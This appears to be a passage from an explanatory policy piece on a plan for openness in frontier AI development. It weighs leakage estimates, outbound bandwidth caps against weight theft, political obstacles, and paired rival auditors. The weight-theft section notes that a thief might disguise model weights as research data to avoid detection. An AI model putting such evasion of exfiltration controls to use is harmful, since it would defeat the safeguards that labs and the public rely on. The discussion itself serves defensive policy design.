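Under full openness, secret projects could also copy the algorithms. The plan's guess is that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness and 47 percent under filtering. Filtering prevents so little leakage because researchers can carry ideas out in their heads. If those guesses are right, filtering gives up most of the public scrutiny for a fairly modest gain in secrecy. But the plan describes its estimates as very rough, and a few leaked ideas could matter more than all the rest.

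To make weights hard to steal, the plan would limit the information leaving a research center to about one megabyte per second and keep a public copy of everything that left. A thief using the whole connection would need about 23 days to steal a model with two trillion weights stored at one byte each. Someone would probably notice, though a thief who disguised the weights as ordinary research data might have a better chance of avoiding detection.

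The plan concedes that leading AI companies and much of the US government would probably oppose full openness. It also concedes that companies might avoid safety research that could make them look bad, a problem Charnock and colleagues also saw with publishing internal failings. The plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China that doesn't exist. Without one, a company that published its algorithms would help rivals that kept theirs secret.

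Governments could adopt one feature of filtered transparency sooner, its use of auditors with opposing interests. Neither American nor Chinese auditors would want to help the other side hide a violation, but an auditor who hopes that a developer will invite her back has much less reason to challenge it. A regulator could get some of the same effect by letting the developer choose one auditor, appointing a second, and requiring both to sign the statement on what the public version leaves out.
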